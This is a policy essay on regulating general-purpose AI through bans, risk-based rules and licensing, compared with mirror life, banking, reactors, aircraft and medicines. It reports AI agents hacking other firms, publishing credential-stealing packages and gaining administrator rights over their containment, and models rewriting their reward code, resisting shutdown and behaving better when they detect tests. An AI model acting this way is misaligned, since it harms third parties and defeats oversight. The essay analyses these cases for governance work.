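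In December 2024, Medzhitov and 37 other scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. Several of the scientists who now oppose creating these bacteria once worked towards it. According to Cuéllar and his co-authors, no one is known to be trying to create them today, and success is probably at least ten years away, although an investment of $500 million to $1 billion might bring it closer. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to thirty years.

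People would lose little by not creating mirror bacteria. The clearest use for them would be to make mirror-image molecules for medicines, and chemists can already do that without a living organism. AI legislators are in a much worse position, because they would have to take useful products away from people who already depend on them.

Support for restraint has grown since the warning, but most of it is voluntary. A German government advisory committee on biological safety backed the main findings in 2025. People at a conference in Asilomar, California, signed a statement saying that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that no immediate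 moratorium followed. The firmest rule so far is a footnote in the American policy of July 2026 that adds the creation of mirror organisms to the research federal agencies may not fund.

Even for mirror life, it is hard to decide where a ban should begin. A mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could help to make drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Scientists met in Manchester in September 2025 to discuss where to draw the line, and Cuéllar and his co-authors say that the red lines are not yet clear. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of its basic parts (BBC Science Focus).

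No one can make a mirror bacterium yet, so the scientists' restraint remains untested. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argues that prevention is the only reliable defence, since the knowledge needed to reproduce a mirror organism could spread quickly once one existed. Some AI campaigners make the same argument about superintelligence. The scientists' example shows that researchers can agree to give up a goal before a disaster, at least when they expect to gain little from it.

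### A proxy that fitted badly

The American ban on "assault weapons", in force from 1994 to 2004, shows the risk of banning the wrong precursor. Shootings are usually deliberate, so the ban is a precedent only in how it was drafted. It prohibited some models by name, along with any semi-automatic rifle that had a detachable magazine and at least two features from a list that included a folding stock, a pistol grip and a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed the bayonet mounts and similar parts and went on selling nearly the same rifles. People could also keep any banned weapon they already owned.

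Criminals had used ordinary handguns in most gun crimes and these weapons in only a small share, so even a ban without loopholes could not have reduced gun deaths by much. The law also banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds. This limit addressed the danger more directly, because magazine size affects how many people a gunman can shoot before reloading. Some researchers link the ban to fewer deaths in mass shootings, but others find the effect too small to measure.

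### Five conditions, and how AI meets them

Bans on the causes of accidents work best when the cause is known and separable from useful activity, substitutes exist, only a few producers need to be controlled, and compliance can be checked. By these criteria, general-purpose AI as a whole is closer to pathogen research than to CFCs, although some activities within it are easier to ban.

| Condition | CFCs | Risky pathogen research | Nuclear weapons | Mirror bacteria | General-purpose AI |
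|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cause | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, in theory | Partly |
| Separable from useful activity | Mostly | Poorly | Partly | Mostly | Poorly |
| Substitutes | Yes | Some | For open-air tests only | Yes | Disputed |
| Few producers | Yes | No | Yes | None yet | At the frontier |
| Checkable | Yes | Weakly | Mostly | Not yet clear | Chips yes, behaviour no |

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which is a good argument against waiting for certainty before banning something. But the negotiators knew which substances to list, because chemists had explained in 1974 how CFCs could destroy ozone. Researchers can describe how an AI system might escape control, but they can't say which training run would produce one that does. Legislators drafting an AI ban have a list of worrying abilities, but much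 less evidence about which of them matter.

AI differs most from these earlier cases in how hard it is to remove the hazard without losing something useful. A refrigerator still works without CFCs, but an AI agent that can't find flaws in software is a worse programmer. A ban on a practice, like the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, is more likely to succeed than a ban on an ability.

Whether AI has substitutes depends on what people want it for. Opponents of a ban argue that nothing else can do as wide a range of work as a general-purpose model. Supporters point to specialised systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins or read mammograms, which could provide some of the medical benefits with little risk of escape. A freeze on more capable models would also leave today's models available, so users would lose only future improvements. Substitutes may also bring problems of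 their own. The gases that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

A ban is easier to enforce when there are few producers, and only a few companies build the most capable AI models. Most of the advanced chips they use come from a single manufacturer in Taiwan. The CFC industry was similarly concentrated in the 1980s, when DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont came to support limits once it saw a market for alternatives, but AI developers have no comparable replacement to sell. The number of AI producers may also grow. Making CFCs requires a factory, whereas anyone can copy a model that its developer has released for download, and others may learn to train an equally dangerous one with fewer chips.

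Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing or what the finished model can do. CFCs and nuclear explosions leave traces that foreign scientists can detect without anyone's permission. A secret training run leaves nothing in the air, so a country that suspected another of cheating would need access to that country's buildings and records.

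## Risk-based regulation of general-purpose models

The European Union already has some of that access to the companies that sell general-purpose models there. Its AI Office can demand their documents and test their models, and the EU gave it these powers without having to ban anything. The powers are part of risk-based regulation, which the sceptic says in step 4 is the most that law can offer against an outcome nobody wants. The sceptic is assuming there that a regulator can manage the risk. But if no one can recognise a dangerous model in advance, as the sceptic claims in step 3, it is unclear how anyone could estimate how dangerous it is.

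### From uses to models

Risk-based regulation became popular in Britain in the 1990s, when many people thought excessive rules were holding industry back. Regulators would concentrate on the firms that could do the most harm and leave the others alone. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes five tasks that the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin find in every such scheme. The regulator must define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and match its rules and staff to those categories. European meat inspectors can do all five tasks because they can test carcasses for salmonella.

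The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, mostly by what people use them for. Article 5 bans the practices in the top tier. The second tier covers high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams and running power grids. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. For most of these uses, the provider does the assessment itself. In the third tier, which includes chatbots, providers must mainly tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act leaves everything else, such as spam filters, almost unregulated.

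These tiers don't suit a model that is not built for a particular use. The agent that hacks another firm in Case B may only be completing a spreadsheet. That task belongs in the lowest tier, but the agent is dangerous because it is skilled at hacking, whatever its task. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

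Articles 51 and 52 set out which general-purpose models have systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. The Act presumes that any model above the compute threshold has systemic risk, and the Commission can designate others. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but may argue that its model is an exception. Articles 53 and 54 apply more widely, requiring providers of general-purpose models to document them, help the businesses that build on them, respect copyright and summarise the training data. Foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the EU. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

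Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model from theft. The Act's preamble mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", so the legislators had accidents in mind.

### What a provider must do about loss of control

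Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks, but the details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and must show its compliance with the Act by other means. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

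The provider first describes how each risk could arise from its model. It then analyses the risk by reviewing published evidence, testing the model and estimating, in numbers or words, how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must try to bring out the model's full ability and reduce the chance that the model conceals something. The Code requires outside evaluators to take part, with some exceptions.

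Next, the provider compares the result with acceptance criteria it wrote itself. These must include measurable tiers, usually defined by what a model can do, and a margin for error. If the provider judges the risk acceptable, it may proceed. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. By the time of release, it must also send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable.

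| Step | Case B: an agent breaks into another firm's computers | Case C: an upgrade could evade shutdown but never has |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Consider both hacking and loss of control | Consider how the model might evade shutdown |
| Analyse | Give the agent ordinary tasks on a mock network and count its break-ins | Test for the ability in ways the model is unlikely to recognise |
| Compare | Check the results against the provider's own tiers | Do the same, though there may be nothing to compare |
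| Mitigate | Limit the agent's network access and monitor it | Rely on general safeguards if the tests find nothing |
| Report | Send a report by release, and report a serious breach within five days of learning of it | Update the model's report if the upgrade undermines the old one |

The provider could lawfully have gone ahead in both cases. In Case B, it would first have had to test the agent properly and judge the risk acceptable. In Case C, a provider whose competent tests found nothing could release the upgrade, and so could one that discovered the ability but judged its safeguards good enough. A provider that skipped the tests would be in breach even if no harm followed, which is an advantage over a ban on the outcome.

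The rule on acceptance is itself a conditional prohibition. A signatory promises not to continue developing, selling or using a model unless the risk is acceptable. This resembles licensing, except that the signatory decides for itself whether it has met the condition.

### What the EU can enforce now

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A 3% fine would cancel the hypothetical developer's yearly saving of $2.5 billion only if its turnover were at least about $83 billion.

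The AI Office's other powers may matter more. It can appoint experts to test a model, and the Commission can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, both without having to prove that anyone was careless.

The 2026 revision of the Act did not change these duties, but it postponed the rules for high-risk uses. Those rules will apply from December 2027 to systems for purposes such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore has another year to prepare, while the developer of the model used in that software must already have a plan for loss of control.

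### California's published plans

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a risk-management plan. The plan must cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that such a model gets around human oversight. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for the plans. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law requires only "disclosure of intentions".

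A developer can be fined for breaking its plan, but a plan that promises only to take test results into account is hard to break. A developer that kept to its plan could lawfully have gone ahead in Cases B and C. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.04% of the hypothetical developer's $2.5 billion saving.

California's main advantage is that anyone can read companies' plans and compare them. European providers send their full reports to the AI Office, and the public sees a summary at best. CalMatters (2025) notes that California's law also protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are the people most likely to know when a company has ignored its plan.

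### Breaches that no one has to report

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out that many risks of general-purpose models may become apparent only after release. They propose reporting systems like those for accidents in healthcare and transport. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which reviews nine safety-critical industries, found that no such system for AI was yet in wide use. Europe and California now have reporting rules, but the July break-in at Hugging Face exposed gaps in both.

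OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, but it may not have been required to. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Stealing data does not damage physical property. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific use and never adapted it to general-purpose models. The Code and the Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but neither document binds a court.

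The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market, but OpenAI did not intend to release the main model in the July attack. LawAI argues that the duty to report still applied because agents running a second model, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. A future incident might involve only internal models.

Companies may already be reading the rules narrowly. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and the company has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health portal.

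California's rules covered even less. At a legislative hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the July hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Mission Local). Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident apply only after physical harm has occurred. If a foreign state steals a dangerous model, for example, the developer need not report the theft unless someone dies or is injured. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard for the developer to judge.

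LawAI wants California to make certain events reportable whether or not they cause harm, including a model getting around its developer's controls and carrying out a cyberattack by itself. This could produce many reports of trivial escapes, but developers would not have to guess how much each one had changed the risk of catastrophe. Regulators could also use the reports to learn how often safeguards fail. Officials are already working on amendments because an executive order requires them to recommend a definition that would cover incidents like July's.

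A wider definition won't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident. Anthropic found the three intrusions by its models in a July search of about 141,000 records of cyber tests, but the search missed some other records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. LawAI would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting them by not looking.

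### Acting without a probability

Even a regulator with perfect reports would struggle to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Fry, drawing on Julia Black's work, objects that some AI technologies pose no "risk" in the strict sense, because nobody can calculate how probable or how bad the outcome is. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to seize control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control even for the next few months.

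This matters when a precaution is expensive. The hypothetical developer could halve its yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster for $3 billion. The precaution is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.06%, since half of 0.06% of $10 trillion is $3 billion. If the chance is 0.01%, as one expert might estimate, the precaution saves only $0.5 billion a year on average, but if it is 1%, as another might estimate, the precaution saves $50 billion. A regulator who wants duties to be proportionate to the risk must choose between these estimates without much evidence.

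Cheap precautions avoid most of this difficulty. A precaution that costs $30 million and works equally well is worthwhile at any probability above 0.0006%, which is far below either expert's estimate. A regulator can therefore justify requiring tests, records and incident reports without settling the argument about probabilities, though a long pause in development is harder to justify.

### The evidence on loss of control

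*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* shows how far the research is from supporting a numerical estimate. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control. Three of the paper's authors rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all the important aspects of that property, and whether its results would apply outside the experiment. Because some studies dealt with several properties, there were 25 sets of ratings.

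The reviewers classed a study's evidence as speculative if it scored "insufficient" on any of the three questions, weak if it mostly deserved caution, and strong only if it had reasonable scores on most of the questions. They then judged each property and checked how their judgment would change if the raters were stricter or more generous.

| Property | Studies for / against | Judgment | Stricter raters | More generous raters |
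|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting independently | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself to other computers | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Pursuing the wrong goal outside training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting flaws in its scoring | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
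| Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Understanding its own situation | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Deceiving people strategically | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the risk. In one study, researchers trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their own rewards, although nobody had trained them to do so. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate it. The result is worrying, but because the training was artificial, it does not show how often a commercial model would do the same. Some experiments on resisting shutdown have a similar weakness, because they left the model no harmless way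 to achieve its goal.

The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, and one of its judgments already looks out of date. The only study it rated strong found evidence against situational awareness, which includes recognising a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested.

Newer evidence also comes from less artificial settings. In the AI Security Institute's July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while running with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. These runs don't show how often it would do so during ordinary work with its safeguards on.

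Good evidence about the most dangerous properties may never be available in time, because a responsible researcher will not let a model copy itself across the internet to find out whether it can. The review concludes that regulators should invest in better tests but not neglect dangers that are better documented. It does not examine how the eight properties combine, so it cannot show whether a model with several of them would escape. Regulators can use it to decide what to test for, but not to calculate a risk.

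### A company's assessment and its reviewers

Developers still have to reach a conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Others are that the misalignment the company knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, according to the report, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

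The company supports the claim about undetected misalignment with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It acknowledges that models may hide more ability or recognise tests more often than it believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives misalignment an overall rating of "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. That rating is of limited use to a regulator who needs to know whether the yearly chance of disaster is above 0.06%.

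In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

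Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers working this way can check whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is complete, because they do not test the models or search the company's records. The reassurance is also short-lived. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it may rise with each upgrade, even if the company's safety work gets no worse.

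METR had much wider access for a second review, which covered the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. However, METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers to speed up. Outsiders must therefore rely on METR's account of much of that evidence.

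In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR's published criticism is some evidence of its independence, but METR cannot make Anthropic act on that criticism. The European AI Office does have such power, so it could use findings like METR's as grounds for its own tests.

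Companies can also change the criteria they use to judge themselves. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained in October that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also objected that a second plan, which the company wrote to comply with the law, contained no binding rules on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the science changes every few months, but it means that two companies could test identical models, reach opposite decisions and both comply with the Code.

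### Case D and bank regulation after 2008

In Case D, several firms' systems interact and cause a failure that none would cause alone. Suppose that three hospital groups use purchasing agents from different developers. Each agent orders extra stock of a medicine whenever the price rises by 5% in a day, and each extra order raises the price by 2%. If a developer tests its agent alone with a 5% rise, the agent places one extra order and then stops, because a 2% rise is too small to trigger another. When all three agents operate together, their orders raise the price by 6%, so they all order again the next day and continue until the medicine runs out.

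Every developer could truthfully report that its agent had passed its tests. The Code tells signatories to consider whether a model might collude or fail to coordinate with other AI systems, but no provider can properly test its competitors' agents. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that risk-based rules often fail this way because they treat risk as a property of one system, when it can come from interactions between systems. Firms also adapt to the rules, which may push the danger somewhere less visible. He recommends that regulators map these interactions and simulate a rule's effects before adopting it.

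Bank regulators have faced this problem for longer than AI regulators have. No one intends a financial crisis. Before 2008, bank regulators mostly checked whether each bank was safe by itself. During the crisis, banks sold assets to raise cash. This was sensible for each bank, but the sales drove prices down and weakened other banks that held the same assets.

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks keep larger buffers. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank must fund at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A further 2.5% is a buffer that the bank may use in bad times if it restricts dividends and bonuses. National regulators can require a larger buffer during a boom, when risks build up across the whole system, and lower the requirement in a crisis. A buffer absorbs losses whatever their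 cause, so nobody has to predict how the next crisis will start.

Large banks can use their own models to calculate how risky their assets are, much as AI developers assess themselves. When supervisors asked a group of banks to assess the same imaginary portfolio, the results varied widely. Regulators therefore added limits that do not depend on a bank's own estimates. A bank that gives £100 billion of loans a risk weight of 20% needs capital equal to 7% of £20 billion, or £1.4 billion, to cover the minimum requirement and the buffer. A separate rule requires 3% of the full £100 billion, or £3 billion. AI regulators could similarly require every developer to adopt a few safeguards, such as isolated networks for hacking tests, however low the developer's own estimate of the risk.

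Stress tests estimate whether a bank would survive a hypothetical crisis. In 2009, American officials tested the 19 largest banks against a deep recession and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Such tests are only as reliable as their scenarios. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 but needed a government rescue that October.

These tests still examined banks individually. In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England tried a system-wide test with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. It described a sudden market shock, asked each firm what it would do, and worked out the combined effect. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not plan to make, a mismatch that no firm could have discovered by testing itself.

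A similar test would expose the problem with the purchasing agents. A regulator could connect the three agents to a mock market, raise the price by 5% and watch what happens. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires such a test. Hospitals could also keep reserve stocks, limit what an agent may order each day, and retain staff who still know how to buy medicines themselves. These measures would help even if the regulator had not anticipated the particular failure, though hospitals, not developers, would have to pay for them.

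The comparison with banking weakens as the harm grows. Money can absorb a financial loss, and a central bank can lend more of it in an emergency, but no equivalent reserve can restore human control once an AI system has escaped it. Banking supervisors also accept some failures. Fry notes that Australia's prudential regulator calls them inevitable and tries only to make them less likely. Stricter rules for banks have also encouraged lending to move to less regulated funds, as one would expect from Paz's argument.

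Bank supervisors also control entry to the industry, because a bank needs a licence before it can accept deposits. The Commission can order a general-purpose model off the European market, but the developer does not need permission to put it there.

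## Licensing of reactors, aircraft and medicines, and whether it suits AI

Licensing bans an activity for anyone without a licence, so a developer would need permission first. The United States Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015) makes it unlawful to build, possess or use a reactor without a licence. Someone who runs one without a licence breaks the law even if they meant no harm and nothing leaks.

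Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the applicant. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the Food and Drug Administration's reviewer, did not have to prove that the drug was harmful, and could not have done so. She found the company's evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide, and the German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961. It never went on sale in the United States as a sedative.

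This matters most in Case C, where nobody knows that a routine upgrade can evade shutdown. Under the bans and duties described so far, the release goes ahead because the regulator has no grounds to stop it. A licensing requirement could stop it even though nobody knows of the danger, because the developer would first have to show that the model is safe. But licensing is useful only if the developer of a safe model can prove that it is safe, and AI developers may lack the methods that applicants in other industries use to do so.

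### Reactors and the calculated chance of core damage

A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the company must submit a safety analysis report that describes the design, the site, a range of hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent or limit them. NRC staff check the report against detailed regulations, and a committee of independent experts gives its own advice. The NRC must hold a public hearing before it issues a construction permit.

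The company then needs a second licence to run the reactor. Its application must describe the final design and the operating and emergency procedures. It can apply for both licences together, but it can't start the reactor until the plant has passed the inspections and tests listed in the combined licence. The NRC oversees the plant for the rest of its life. Operators must immediately report any accident that could release too much radioactive material, and they can lose their licence if they don't.

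Engineers estimate the chance of a serious accident by multiplying the chances of the events that would lead to it. Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators all fail in one of every 1,000 such outages, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case out of five. This sequence would damage the core about once in 100,000 years. The engineers do the same for every other sequence they can think of and add up the results.

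*SECY-89-102* (Chilk, 1990), a memo, set out the commissioners' view that a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year was a "very useful" benchmark. If each of the roughly 95 American reactors only just met it, core damage would occur at one of them about once a century. But the commissioners considered calculations of this risk too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They would judge case by case whether each plant gave adequate protection, in light of the regulations as a whole, and use the probabilities to find weaknesses in those regulations.

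An AI regulator could therefore issue licences without first agreeing on the probability of disaster, but it would need another basis for its decisions. The NRC relied on detailed rules based on years of experience with pumps, pipes and valves.

The United States is now making reactor licensing faster and more flexible. In March the NRC (2026) announced its first new licensing process since 1989, an optional one for any type of reactor. According to Mondaq, the process relies more on risk calculations, and applicants propose their own measures of risk. For accidents outside the standard set, eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires those measures to meet objectives "acceptable to" the NRC but gives no number. In November the NRC limited its expert advisory committee's work to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy"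 technologies, partly to meet deadlines set by the president (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

### Airliners and one failure in a billion hours

An American airliner needs several approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and each finished plane needs its own airworthiness certificate. At the start of certification, the manufacturer and the FAA agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show it meets them. Years of analysis, ground tests and flight tests follow. Once the plane is in service, the FAA can order repairs or ground every plane of that type.

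Aviation limits the chance of a critical failure to one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit comes from an overall aim of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from failures in the plane's systems. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident on a large airliner, each must be 100 times rarer than that.

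Nobody can confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours by flying, since one plane would need about 114,000 years to fly that long. Engineers rely on backups instead. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is wrong if one fault, such as a broken power supply, can stop both pumps. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) therefore advises designers that one safeguard is seldom enough and that they should consider further failures on the same flight, including hidden ones.

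Software does not wear out like a pump, so the aviation industry controls how engineers write it. Under a standard called DO-178, they must trace the code back to written requirements and test it against them. Levy and Perl report that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified this way. That record is only partly reassuring, because software can meet its requirements and still crash a plane if the requirements are wrong.

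### Medicines and evidence from patients

A company that has tested a new drug in the laboratory and on animals must apply to the FDA before giving it to people. It usually tries the drug on 20 to 100 volunteers in phase 1, to study its safety and find a suitable dose. In phase 2, researchers give the drug to up to several hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients. The FDA then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. It has no general numerical target, because patients may accept side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill.

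The FDA approves a drug for a named use. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, but the company may not promote it for them. After approval, the agency continues to collect reports of side effects, because trials are too small to reveal rare ones. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no such case. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. About 80 million people had taken it by 2004, when Merck withdrew it after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

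### The Boeing 737 MAX

Licensing failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air.

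The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing's safety assessment rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. That rating made it acceptable to rely on a single sensor. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but FAA officials who needed to know this were not fully informed. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

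On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS shortly after take-off from Jakarta. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the plane fell into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to such a fault but let the planes keep flying. In December, its own analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China grounded the plane the next day. The FAA did so on 13 March, after most other regulators.

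The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower the pilots. Pilots must also practise for such failures in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about such systems, gave the agency the power to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and introduced penalties for pressuring those employees.

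The software did what Boeing had specified. The fatal mistake was Boeing's assumption about pilots, which the regulator had not properly checked. The plane's status as an upgrade contributed, because Boeing wanted it similar enough to earlier 737s that pilots would need little new training. An AI licensing authority would face the same pressure in Case C, where the developer has a strong incentive to describe its upgrade as routine.

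Licensing still limited the damage. Flight recorders helped investigators find the cause, and regulators could ground the fleet of fewer than 400 planes within days. AI developers may not be able to withdraw a dangerous system so easily.

### Whether AI developers could supply the evidence

Reactor and aircraft engineers can often predict failures because they understand the physics. For example, they can calculate how a crack will spread through a wing. AI researchers cannot yet calculate what a training run will produce, but licensing might still be possible. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing exactly how they worked, because they could observe the effects on patients. Trials might similarly make up for AI researchers' ignorance, but they could mislead in a way that drug trials do not, because some AI models detect when they are being tested and behave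 better until the test is over.

Multiplying probabilities is also less reliable for AI. Suppose that an agent can cause harm only if it escapes its isolated network, a monitor misses the escape and the staff fail to stop it. If each of these has a 1% chance, multiplying them gives a combined chance of one in a million. The true chance may be higher because an agent, unlike a burst pipe, may try thousands of routes until it finds a weak one. The flaw that lets it out may also let it switch off the monitor. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the software that was supposed to contain them.

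The purpose of a product also limits what an applicant must prove. A drug company tests its drug on patients with a particular disease, and an airliner has to be safe only within certain speeds and altitudes. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, and most do one job, such as detecting signs of a stroke in a brain scan. A general-purpose model has no such limits. An authority could license a particular use of one, such as an agent that buys hospital supplies within a daily spending limit. That would help in Case B, where an agent breaks into another firm's computers during an ordinary task, but the underlying model would keep all its other abilities.

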